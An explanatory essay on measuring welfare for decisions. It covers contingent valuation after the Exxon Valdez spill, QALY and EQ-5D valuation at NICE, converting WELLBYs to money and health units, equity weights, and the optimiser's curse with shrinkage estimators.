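The American public already owned the coast that Exxon polluted, so the appropriate measure of the damage was willingness to accept (WTA), the compensation people would need for the loss. Carson and colleagues asked about willingness to pay (WTP) instead, because people don't believe they could personally sell a public coastline and so find the WTA question implausible.

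Measuring willingness to pay (WTP) rather than willingness to accept (WTA) probably lowered the Exxon Valdez total a great deal. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average, and about ten times for public and other non-market goods. A larger review by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt in 2014 used an average that is less sensitive to extreme results and found a ratio of 3.3. A ratio of 3 would raise the lower-bound total from $4.9 billion to $14.6 billion.

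Standard economic theory predicts some gap between what people would pay for something and what they would demand to go without it, because income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The effect is tiny for small sums. Suppose Ann earns $50,000, and a programme is always worth as much to her as a 1% rise in income. She would need $500 to go without it. She would be as well off with the programme and $49,505 ($50,000 / 1.01) as with $50,000 and no programme, so she would pay at most $495 for it.

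Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap also depends on whether money can buy a substitute. Suppose Ann's utility from income is −1 divided by her income, so each extra dollar helps her less and the total benefit of extra money is limited. If losing a unique landscape would be as bad for her as losing half her income, she would pay up to that half, $25,000, to save it, but no sum could fully compensate her for losing it.

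This explanation fits poorly with surveys in which people offer only a small part of their income. Suppose Ann would pay $30 for the escort ships but would need $210 to go without them. If she receives the $210 and no ships, she is as well off as she would be with the ships and her old income, so she would give up the whole $210 to get the ships. The extra $210 of income has therefore raised her WTP from $30 to $210, which means she would spend 86% of the extra money on this one programme. Horowitz and McConnell made this argument in 2003 and concluded that the observed ratios are too high for the standard theory. People seem unlikely to spend extra income this way, since only 17 of the 1,043 people in the Exxon Valdez survey voted to pay more than 1% of what they earned.

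In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants, who then asked a median of $7.12 to sell them. Buyers offered $2.87. A third group, who had no mugs, chose between receiving a mug and receiving cash, and they valued the mug at $3.12. The sellers and the third group both chose between going home with a mug and going home with money, so income and substitutes can't explain why the sellers asked for more than twice as much. The usual explanation is that giving something up feels like a loss, and people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But part of the gap may come from misunderstanding the task, because in 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made it disappear for mugs by training people, letting them practise and keeping their answers anonymous.

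Whatever causes the gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), an optimiser has to use one measure or the other. For example, residents might be willing to pay $1 million in total to save a wood but need $3 million to accept its loss. If felling the wood would earn $2 million, an optimiser using WTP would fell it, while one using WTA would keep it.

### Whether people pay more for more

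If people value a good, they should normally pay more for a larger amount of it. A scope test checks this. In the best-known example, which Exxon funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets to stop migrating birds from landing in them and dying. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

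The method was still fairly new at the time. Desvousges (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, recalls that only two prominent national studies of changes in water quality existed when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and that neither valued a major oil spill. Defenders of contingent valuation point out that the bird questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds, with "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" for the three groups. A respondent who looked at the percentages would have seen three small and similar harms. This is a good reason not to condemn every survey because of this one, but it also means that whether respondents notice a hundredfold difference in deaths can depend on whether the deaths are given as a percentage or a number.

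Researchers increasingly measure the response to scope with an elasticity, the percentage change in WTP divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. An elasticity of 1 means that people would pay twice as much for twice the amount. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds, the elasticity is about 0.02. Elasticities should often be below 1, because people may care less about each additional unit. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a study in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat and almost nothing for another hectare beyond 200. They also report that one review suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as the minimum for an adequate response. For 100 times as many birds, WTP would have to be about 2.5 times as high to reach an elasticity of 0.2, and 10 times as high to reach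 0.5.

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which writes the American rules for oil spill damages, asked a panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could rely on contingent valuation. The panel concluded in 1993 that such surveys could provide useful information if they followed strict guidelines, including random samples, in-person interviews, careful testing of the questionnaire and a yes-or-no vote. The study for Alaska had already met most of them. The panel also wanted researchers to test for scope. In 1994 it added that the test should be whether answers are "implausibly unresponsive" to the amount of damage, rather than whether a difference is statistically significant, since almost any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

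Many studies fail even the easier statistical test. Chung cites a review by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies of goods that people value without using found no significant difference between groups asked about different amounts of the good. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. Average willingness to pay was 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large one, and the difference between these two was the only statistically significant one.

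Lopes and Kipperberg collect 13 possible explanations for such failures. People may doubt that anyone could prevent the largest spill, for example, or the sample may be too small. When they adjusted for several of these in the Norwegian data, the response to scope improved. The adjustments may well be right, but a researcher who can try many of them after seeing the results is more likely to find one that makes the survey pass the scope test.

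The choice of estimator can also determine whether the same responses agree with theory. Whitehead and colleagues repeated 52 tests in which theory predicts which group should pay more, including tests of scope, health risks and hypothetical payment. With one estimator, 73% of the tests found a significant difference in the expected direction at the 90% level, compared with 37% for another estimator common in policy work.

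Some careful studies do pass the scope test, which checks whether willingness to pay rises with the size of the benefit. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, half the respondents were told about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation, and the other half were also told about injuries to dolphins, corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Support was higher for the longer list at every tax level, and the lower bound for mean willingness to pay rose from $136 to $153. It is hard to say whether this 13% increase is large enough, because nobody knows how much worse the longer list is in any common unit.

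In Chung's experiment the amounts were comparable, and the elasticity was just under 0.6 with both the headset and the video. However, each participant valued both areas, so they could see that one was larger and adjust their answers to be consistent. Respondents in the bird study saw only one number. Chung's result shows that people will pay more for more forest when they can compare two areas, but a survey about one forest programme doesn't let them make that comparison.

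### Embedding and the adding-up test

A related problem is embedding, in which people may give a similar sum for a small good and for a much broader one that contains it. In 1992 Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group what they would pay for better environmental services, including preparation for disasters. They asked a second group only about preparing for disasters, and a third only about rescue equipment and trained staff. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25. But when the first group had to divide up the sum they had offered, the median amount they set aside for rescue equipment and staff was $1.

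Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction. If people pay for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, the size of the cause matters little. Economists would also expect people to offer somewhat less after paying for other things, because they have less money left and may feel that those things already cover part of the need. But this hardly explains a fall from $25 to $1 when the sums are such a small part of people's income. Carson and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by asking about one programme and stating clearly what it would not protect, such as any coast outside Prince William Sound.

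Because of embedding, passing a scope test is not enough. If 200,000 birds had been worth $100 and 2,000 birds $80, the difference could be statistically significant and still far too small. The stricter adding-up test divides a good into parts. One group values the whole, another the first part, another the second part *given that the first is already in place*, and so on. The values of the parts should add up to the value of the whole. The condition in italics matters because the parts can be substitutes. If either of two lakes alone is worth $80 to Ben and both together are worth $100, the second is worth only $20 once he has the first, and the two values add up to $100.

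In 2015 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied this test to improvements in the water quality of rivers and lakes. The values of the four parts added up to about three times the value of the whole. Suppose the whole is worth $100 per household, each part appears to be worth $75, and each part costs $50. An optimiser that evaluated each part separately would approve all four and spend $200 on something worth $100.

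John Whitehead objected that the data were poor, with many people still saying yes at the highest prices, and that the questions did not match the theory of the test. In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, he tried three other estimators, two of which showed no significant difference between the whole and the sum of the parts. This is weak evidence that the values add up, because noisy data can hide a large difference.

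The blog post *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025) describes the reply that Desvousges, Mathews and Train published in 2020. They wrote that Whitehead had made calculation errors, such as adding up medians as if they were means, and that the test failed in every valid model once they corrected these errors. They also examined 15 data sets from Whitehead's papers and found the same faults he had criticised in theirs. Whitehead (2024) accepts one mistake but says his conclusions survive it, and defends his other choices as mostly standard practice. The finding about the 15 data sets is damaging whoever is right about the test, because it suggests these faults are normal in contingent valuation.

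### Whether no number would be better

In 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman argued that contingent valuation had not solved its three main problems: hypothetical answers, the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP), and insensitivity to scope. He thought people largely invented their answers, and that a government would do better to rely on expert judgement with no number. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes critics who likewise argue that including such values can make damage assessments arbitrary.

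Richard Carson replied that leaving out passive use value amounts to setting it at zero in the decision. Economists working on the Exxon Valdez case put the value of lost recreation at about $4 million. If Exxon had owed only that, damaging a coast that the public had set aside for protection would have cost the company almost nothing.

Tim Haab, Whitehead and colleagues replied in 2013 that Hausman had cited the evidence selectively and that many studies pass scope tests. Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao were more cautious in 2012. They accepted that serious problems remained, but thought that in most cases a carefully produced figure had become more useful than none. Carson and Hanemann say that no general claim about contingent valuation is valid unless it specifies the application and its quality.

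The strength of Hausman's case depends on the decision. Every summary of the Exxon Valdez votes, from $2.8 billion to $8.8 billion, is hundreds of times larger than $4 million. Even if people overstated their WTP fivefold, the lowest total would still be about $560 million, which is enough to show that a shipping company should take costly precautions. After the spill, the Coast Guard introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. A tanker later had steering trouble and was about 100 feet from the rocks when its escort ship pushed it away.

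An error of 50% could decide a choice between two conservation programmes with similar costs, and many of the methodological choices in this section change the figure by more than that. Experts would not obviously give better valuations, because they know more about how many birds a spill will kill but have no special knowledge of how much the public cares.

### Settled values or values made up on the spot

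Jorgensen (2023), in *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method*, reports that when people in sound studies state their willingness to pay on two occasions, their answers usually correlate at between 0.50 and 0.70. Krueger and Schkade found a similar correlation, 0.59, for life satisfaction.

People may have a settled value that surveys measure with noise. Alternatively, most people may never have thought about what an escort ship in Alaska is worth to them, and may construct a value during the interview from the description, the price and their general attitudes. Repeating a survey does little to distinguish these interpretations. Someone who loves birds would construct a high value both times, so the answers would still correlate, and averages would be steady too. When a different organisation repeated the Exxon Valdez survey two years later, it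 got almost identical estimates. This suggests that the sampling and interviewing were reliable, but it does not show that another reasonable questionnaire would have given the same figure.

A better test changes something that carries no information about the good. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products. The students then bid real money. Those with the highest numbers bid about three times as much as those with the lowest, although they could see that the digits were arbitrary. Students still bid more for the better of two bottles of wine. If people had settled values and noisy answers, both groups' bids would have scattered around the same average. Later experiments have found weaker effects, so the factor of three is probably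 too high in general.

The Exxon Valdez votes are less clear evidence that people construct their values when asked, even though acceptance of $60 depended heavily on the earlier price. People can learn something about a public programme's cost and quality from its price, so someone with a settled value may also respond to the earlier price.

Jorgensen proposes asking each person to respond to several prices in random order and checking whether the answers agree. This measures random error in a single interview, without assuming that values stay the same for months. But someone who makes up a value at the first question and then sticks to it would also give consistent answers. Because the order is random, researchers could also compare people by the first price they saw. If respondents had settled values and understood that the prices were random, the groups' averages should differ only by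 chance. If people who saw $10 first averaged $30 and people who saw $120 first averaged $70, interviewing more people would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which one the government should use.

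## Converting wellbeing, health and money into one unit

A charity evaluator who compares two kinds of therapy can work entirely in WELLBYs. But an optimiser that compares therapy with malaria prevention, or a new drug with a new road, needs an exchange rate because evaluators report these effects in different units. The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* (2026) describes how Founders Pledge, which advises donors, might choose between spending $100,000 on therapy from StrongMinds and spending it on seasonal malaria medicine. Evaluators usually measure therapy in WELLBYs and malaria programmes in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so averting one is roughly the same as gaining a QALY.

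Converting a result usually takes several multiplications, and proportional errors multiply too. To put a money value on therapy, an analyst might multiply the initial fall in depression by how long it lasts, by the life satisfaction points each unit of that fall produces, and by the value of a point in pounds. If each of the last three factors is 25% too high, the answer is 1.25³, or 1.95, times the true value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If each of the three factors is typically 1.5 times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the answer is typically about 2 times too high or too low. But an analyst who is hopeful about therapy may err upwards every time, and if all three factors are 1.5 times too high, the answer is 3.4 times too high.

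The value of a saved year is average satisfaction minus the neutral point, so an error in the neutral point changes that value by a larger percentage when average satisfaction is low. In the bed net calculation, average satisfaction was 4.95, so raising the neutral point from 0.5 to 1 cuts the value of a saved year from 4.45 to 3.95, or by 11%. If average satisfaction were 2, the same change would cut it from 1.5 to 1, or by a third.

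### Three ways to value a state of health

Health economists value health states on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They have three common methods for placing a state on this scale.

- Standard gamble: the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death, but no more, values the state at 0.8.
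- Time trade-off: the respondent says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. An answer of eight years gives 0.8.
- Rating scale: the respondent marks the state on a line from the worst imaginable health, at 0, to the best, at 100. If they put the state at 70 and being dead at 10, its value is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.67.

When researchers use all three methods for the same state, the standard gamble usually gives the highest value and the rating scale the lowest. Suppose Ann thinks a year with back pain is 80% as good as a healthy year. If she is cautious in gambles, so that her utility is the square root of how good she thinks an outcome is, the standard gamble gives √0.8, or 0.89, and she accepts at most an 11% risk of death to be cured. In the time trade-off, she gives up her last years. If she cares 5% less about each successive year, she will accept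 7.6 healthy years in place of ten with back pain, which gives 0.76. She sacrifices nothing on the rating scale, so she may only be placing back pain among other illnesses. We can suppose she gives the marks in the list above.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. A £6,000 treatment that rids Ann of back pain for a year costs about £57,000 per QALY by the standard gamble, £25,000 by the time trade-off and £18,000 by the rating scale. NICE would normally reject it on the first figure and could accept it on the other two.

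States worse than being dead need a further rule. In the British study of the 1990s, interviewers asked how much of a ten-year period would have to be healthy to make the whole period as good as dying at once. If someone judges eight years in the state followed by two healthy years to be as good as dying at once, the value is −2/8, or −0.25. But someone who could bear only three months in the state, followed by 9.75 healthy years, gets −9.75/0.25, or −39, and would cancel out 39 people who valued the state at 1. The researchers therefore divided the healthy years by the whole ten years, which turns −39 into −0.975. They had good statistical reasons, but the rule also affects how much the people who most feared a state can lower its value.

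### A new value set for the same answers

Researchers can't put every trial patient through a time trade-off, so patients fill in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Analysts then look up each patient's answers in a value set estimated from interviews with the general public.

The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three possible answers to each question. Under its British value set, someone with moderate pain and moderate anxiety scores 1 − 0.081 − 0.123 − 0.071, or 0.725. If the pain becomes extreme, the score drops to 0.193. About half of that drop comes from a 0.269 deduction for having an extreme problem of any kind.

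The newer EQ-5D-5L has five possible answers to each question. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) used a form of the time trade-off to value 102 health states and estimated values for the rest. Each of the 1,200 adults who took part in 2023 valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by the health economics society ISPOR. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities lower the score more than they did in the 1990s.

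Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, redid the calculations behind 39 past NICE decisions. They had no new patient data, so they used a statistical model to convert the old scores. They changed nothing else in the calculations.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
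| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other illnesses, longer life | 11 | up in 7 cases, down in 4 | down in 7 cases, up in 4 |
| Other illnesses, better quality of life only | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The pattern arises because the new set gives higher values to most states, especially severe ones, so the values lie closer together. Suppose an illness scores 0.5 under the old set and 0.65 under the new one, and a milder form of it scores 0.8 and 0.85. A drug that adds a year of life with the illness gains 0.5 QALYs under the old set and 0.65 under the new. A drug that turns a year of the illness into a year of the milder form gains 0.3 QALYs under the old set and 0.2 under the new. If the first drug costs £15,000 and the second £7,500, the first drug's cost per QALY falls from £30,000 to about £23,000, while the second's rises from £25,000 to £37,500. The change of value set alone therefore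 makes the second drug, previously the better value of the two, too expensive for NICE.

Some pairs of states also rank in the opposite order under the two sets, so the same change in a patient's health can raise the score under one set and lower it under the other. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't correct this.

NICE proposed the switch in April in its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), arguing that preferences collected in the early 1990s no longer represent the public and that methods have improved since. It accepted that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Treatments that looked worse under the new values included ones for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the trade association of British drug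 companies. Under the April proposal, the new values apply only to evaluations that start after the manuals change, and NICE won't reopen old decisions just because of the new values. Two drugs with the same cost and effects could therefore get different verdicts because NICE started assessing them at different times.

It is hard to tell how much of the change reflects different preferences. *Valuing health-related quality of life* presents an earlier value set for the same five-level questionnaire, with the worst state at −0.285. NICE never adopted that set, because independent reviewers had doubts about its data and statistical model. Rowen and colleagues put the worst state at −0.567, close to the 1990s value of −0.594. Their study had outside checks at every stage and is probably the better guide. But the two studies used the same questionnaire and got such different values for the worst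 state that some of the difference is surely due to method.

### What a point of life satisfaction is worth in pounds

HM Treasury's 2021 guidance values one WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains the reasoning, and the two ends of the range come from different methods.

The lower end starts from the value of a QALY:

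1. The Treasury values a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 after adjusting for inflation and economic growth to 2019.
2. People with no health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8.
3. A state as bad as being dead corresponds to a life satisfaction of 1.
4. A QALY is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year, and a point is worth £70,158 / 7, or £10,023.

The third step is a judgement. Peasgood and colleagues' small survey put the neutral point at about 2, which would give £11,693. The Treasury's paper argues that 2 is too high, because many more people report a satisfaction of 2 or less than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, since people have many reasons to stay alive besides being satisfied with life.

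The first step, choosing a money value for a QALY, matters more. Dividing NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY by seven gives £3,600 to £5,000 per point. The Treasury's QALY value comes from what people say they would pay to reduce risks to their lives, while NICE's range is what it will let the health service spend to gain a QALY. A government that used NICE's range inside the health service and the Treasury's value elsewhere would pay at least twice as much for the same improvement outside the health service.

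The upper end, £16,000, is based on the effect of income on life satisfaction. Economists usually assume that life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income), so a 1% rise in income raises everyone's satisfaction by the same amount. A small amount of extra money then raises satisfaction by b × (extra money / income), so one point of satisfaction is worth income / b. *Measuring life satisfaction*, by HACT, an organisation that advises housing associations, traces the £16,000 to research by Fujiwara and Dass. In that research, 282 people each made ten choices between combinations of income and life satisfaction, which gave a b of 1.96. For a household on £30,000 a year, a point is worth £30,000 / 1.96, or about £15,300.

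Other studies that HM Treasury reviewed give much lower values of b, and so much higher values for a point.

| Evidence on income | b | Value of a point at an income of £30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £231,000 |
| Swedish lottery winners, long-term effect | 0.35 to 0.50 | £60,000 to £86,000 |
| East Germans after reunification | 0.5 | £60,000 |
| British lottery winners, short-term effect | 1.7 | £17,600 |
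| Choices between income and life satisfaction | 1.96 | £15,300 |

HM Treasury had reasons to prefer the bottom of the table. Happiness may itself raise earnings, which undermines the first estimate. The Swedish winners got over $100,000 each and had years to adapt, whereas most policies change people's circumstances only slightly. Appraisal is also meant to reflect what people would give up now. But the Treasury acknowledges that people often mispredict what will make them happy, and that the long-term effects may be closer to the truth. Someone who wants to maximise satisfaction itself, rather than satisfy people's preferences, has good reason to prefer the Swedish figures.

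The two routes also agree partly because one of the Treasury's criteria was rough consistency with values the government already used. At a b of 0.35, one point for one year would be worth about £80,000, more than a whole year of healthy life, which the authors regarded as implausible. But that result could equally mean that the QALY value is too low.

Different ways of converting wellbeing into money can give values far enough apart to change a policy decision. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's data, unemployed Americans placed themselves 0.662 of a rung lower on the Cantril ladder. At £13,000 a point, that loss is worth about £8,600 for a year of unemployment. Valuing the same loss by the effect of income on wellbeing in the same data gave $226,000, and that figure changes if the steps on the scale are unequal.

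HM Treasury chose a fixed price per point instead of the logarithmic formula because the formula gives one large loss a higher value than several small losses with the same total. With b = 1.96 and incomes of £30,000, compensating one person for a loss of 0.7 points costs about £12,900, while compensating seven people for a loss of 0.1 points each costs about £11,000 in total. At a fixed £13,000 per point, the total is £9,100 in both cases.

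HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the new edition of its main appraisal manual, leaves the detail of many topics to supplementary guidance such as the 2021 document. Parkes gives the current value as £15,920. This is 22% above £13,000, roughly in line with the rise in prices since 2019.

### Income and equity weights

Willingness to pay (WTP) gives more weight to the wellbeing of people with higher incomes, whereas a fixed price per point weights everyone's equally. Suppose Ann earns £15,000, Ben earns £60,000, and a new park would raise each person's life satisfaction by 0.1 for a year. If both fit the formula with a b of 1.96, Ann would pay about £770 for the park and Ben about £3,060, because losing £770 would lower Ann's life satisfaction as much as losing £3,060 would lower Ben's. An optimiser that adds up WTP would therefore build the park near two people like Ben rather than four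 people like Ann.

Equity weights are meant to correct for this. The usual formula multiplies each person's money by (reference income / own income)^η, where η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With a reference income of £30,000:

| Value of the park | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted WTP | £770 | £3,060 |
| Weighted, η = 1 | £1,530 | £1,530 |
| Weighted, η = 1.3 | £1,880 | £1,240 |
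| At £13,000 per WELLBY | £1,300 | £1,300 |

An η of 1 matches the logarithmic formula exactly, so the weights make Ann's and Ben's WTP equal. HM Treasury uses 1.3 when it adjusts the QALY for economic growth. If 1.3 is correct, Ann's and Ben's unweighted WTP would differ by more than a factor of four, and weights with an η of 1.3 would make them equal. If the logarithmic formula is correct, those same weights give Ann's wellbeing 1.5 times as much weight as Ben's. Some planners would welcome that as priority for the worse off, but they should know whether they are correcting a measurement or adding a moral judgement. NICE separates the two by multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions openly as extra weight, not as an estimate of the benefit's size.

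Mixing units can bring the problem back. If a programme gives Ann and Ben £1,000 each, an analyst who records the money directly counts £1,000 for both. An analyst who first converts it into life satisfaction, again with a b of 1.96, and then values each point at £13,000 gets £1,640 for Ann and £420 for Ben. A department that values a park in WELLBYs and a tax cut in pounds therefore gives poor people full weight when it assesses the park but too little when it assesses the tax cut.

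### StrongMinds in WELLBYs and in QALYs

The Happier Lives Institute's 2023 estimate for StrongMinds was 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, while GiveWell's was 17. The largest reason for the gap was their different estimates of the benefit to patients' families, which alone accounted for a factor of 2.25. Few trials had measured how therapy affects patients' relatives, so both organisations relied heavily on judgement.

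The result mattered to GiveWell because it was then looking for programmes about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. StrongMinds was close to that standard at the institute's ratio of 9.2 but far below it at GiveWell's ratio of 2.3.

The comparison between bed nets and therapy depends on the unit as well as the size of each effect. In the earlier bed net calculation, $1,000 buys 16.7 years of life. The table's WELLBY column uses the earlier total of 74 for those years, which assumes a neutral point of 0.5. The QALY column counts each of them as one healthy year, and converts every seven WELLBYs from therapy into one QALY, as in the Treasury's calculation.

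| Per $1,000 | WELLBYs | QALYs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StrongMinds, Happier Lives Institute, 2023 | 77 | 11.0 |
| StrongMinds, Happier Lives Institute, 2024 | 40 | 5.7 |
| StrongMinds, GiveWell, 2023 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Bed nets | 74 | 16.7 |

On the institute's 2023 estimate, StrongMinds narrowly beats bed nets in WELLBYs but clearly loses in QALYs, even though the patients, costs and effects are the same. The rankings differ because the Treasury's exchange rate of seven points describes a healthy person in Britain, while the WELLBY column values a year of life at only 4.45 points because the people who receive bed nets report lower satisfaction. Using 4.45 as the exchange rate in both columns would put StrongMinds ahead in QALYs too, by 17.3 to 16.7. But it would also mean accepting that saving someone's life is worth less if they are less satisfied with it, which many people who use QALYs would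 refuse to say about the poor. On GiveWell's estimate, bed nets win in either unit, so a donor who accepts its figures doesn't need to settle the exchange rate.

According to The Unjournal, the two organisations' estimates span a factor of 16, much wider than the gap between their 2023 best guesses. The Unjournal's *About This Workshop* adds that estimates for StrongMinds vary by an order of magnitude depending on how analysts value WELLBYs relative to DALYs.

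### The Unjournal's 2026 workshop

Because of that uncertainty, The Unjournal held an online workshop on 16 March 2026 with researchers and two large funders, Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving. It focused on whether WELLBYs are reliable enough for comparing programmes and how to convert them into DALYs or QALYs. Daniel Benjamin and Miles Kimball were to present their work on calibration questions, and Caspar Kaiser was to discuss obstacles to using WELLBYs.

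The Unjournal published the definitions and a set of questions for participants to answer with numbers and ranges. It had also planned to publish a summary for funders and the participants' estimates. After the workshop, The Unjournal promised on its site that key materials would follow soon, but the site listed no agreed exchange rate.

As a shortcut, some funders treat an improvement of one standard deviation as equal across measures. The Happier Lives Institute and Founders Pledge do this for different mental health questionnaires and life satisfaction. But a standard deviation depends on who takes part. Suppose depression scores have a standard deviation of 6 points in the general population but 4 in a trial that admits only depressed people. A fall of 4 points is then 0.67 standard deviations using the general population's figure and 1 using the trial's, so switching to the trial's figure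 raises the estimated WELLBYs by half.

Another question asked how many times as much a funder would have to spend to achieve the same welfare using WELLBYs instead of the best available measure. An answer of 1.1 would mean that $110,000 guided by WELLBYs does as much good as $100,000 guided by the better measure, so switching would be worthwhile only if the extra surveys and analysis cost less than $10,000. An answer of 3 would raise that limit to $200,000.

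## What optimisation does to a welfare measure

Suppose a grant-maker has trial results for 100 programmes, each of which really raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points. The trials are unbiased, but each result is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The grant-maker funds the programme with the highest result, which on average will be about 0.8 points. If the programme stays the same, the result of a second trial will on average be 0.3. The first result was too high because choosing the highest result meant choosing the one with the largest upward error.

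### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed how to correct for it. We can estimate its size by assuming that each score is the true value plus an error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If all n options are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error.

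Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations. The probability that all n errors are below x is then Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and averaging over that distribution gives

expected excess = σ × ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a more general version that also covers the second-largest error, the third-largest and so on. A computer can evaluate the integral, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The last column of the table applies the results to programmes with a true effect of 0.3 and a σ of 0.2.

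| Equally good options | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the noise | Average best result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of options, n. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The excess is also proportional to σ. Quadrupling the size of every trial halves σ, which removes about as much of the excess as cutting the list from 1,000 options to ten.

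Real differences between the options reduce the excess, because a lucky error is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler simulated choices between three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. The best option won 73% of the time when that distance was one standard deviation of the noise, and 92% when it was two. Their original figures for the excess were much too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The figure for a distance of one standard deviation rose from 0.22 to 0.54.

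### Shrinking the scores

The correction is to move every score towards the average for options of its kind. Suppose true effects have mean m and variance τ² across programmes, and the noise has variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a programme's true effect is

m + R × (score − m), where R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

R is the reliability of the programme estimates, not of the survey question. A question that measures individuals poorly can still produce reliable estimates if the trials are large and the programmes differ a lot.

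In the example, suppose the 100 true effects vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. R is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. The best result will average 0.86, and shrinking it gives an estimated true effect of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.56, or 0.41, which is less than half the measured effect. The grant-maker still gains by choosing the winner, since a programme chosen at random would have an effect of 0.3 on average.

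Shrinking the scores leaves the ranking unchanged if they are all equally reliable, but can change it when some options have much better evidence than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice between 15 charities with solid evidence and 15 speculative ones. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved in both groups, but the errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the first group and 200 for the second. A speculative charity had the highest raw score 93% of the time. Yet a donor who always funded the highest-scoring charity with solid evidence saved nearly twice as many lives as one who funded the highest-scoring charity overall. The formula gives an R of 0.8 for solid evidence and 0.2 for speculative evidence, so with an average effect of zero, a speculative charity has to score four times as high to rank equally after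 shrinking.

The campaign against lead exposure in Ghana, which had the lowest cost per WELLBY in the list by Plant and colleagues, is a candidate for this correction. It produces an estimated 108 WELLBYs per $1,000, against 49 for Friendship Bench. Suppose the average programme produces 10 and Friendship Bench's estimate has a reliability of 0.8. The correction then shrinks that estimate to about 41, and the Ghana campaign stays ahead only if its own estimate, which is based on two non-experimental studies, has a reliability above about 0.32. Its reliability may well be that high, but the raw ranking doesn't show whether it is.

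Nobody observes true effects, so evaluators have to estimate how much they vary. One way is to subtract the variance of the noise from the variance of the scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such quantities from the whole set of options. However, small errors in the noise variance can change the result substantially. In the example, the scores have a variance of 0.05. If noise accounts for 0.045 of this instead of 0.04, R falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

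Besides the sampling error that trials report, the noise includes errors such as differences between programmes in how keen patients are to please the interviewer. An evaluator who takes σ from the published standard errors will therefore shrink the scores too little. But an error that affects every programme equally doesn't change which one scores highest, so counting it as noise shrinks the scores too much.

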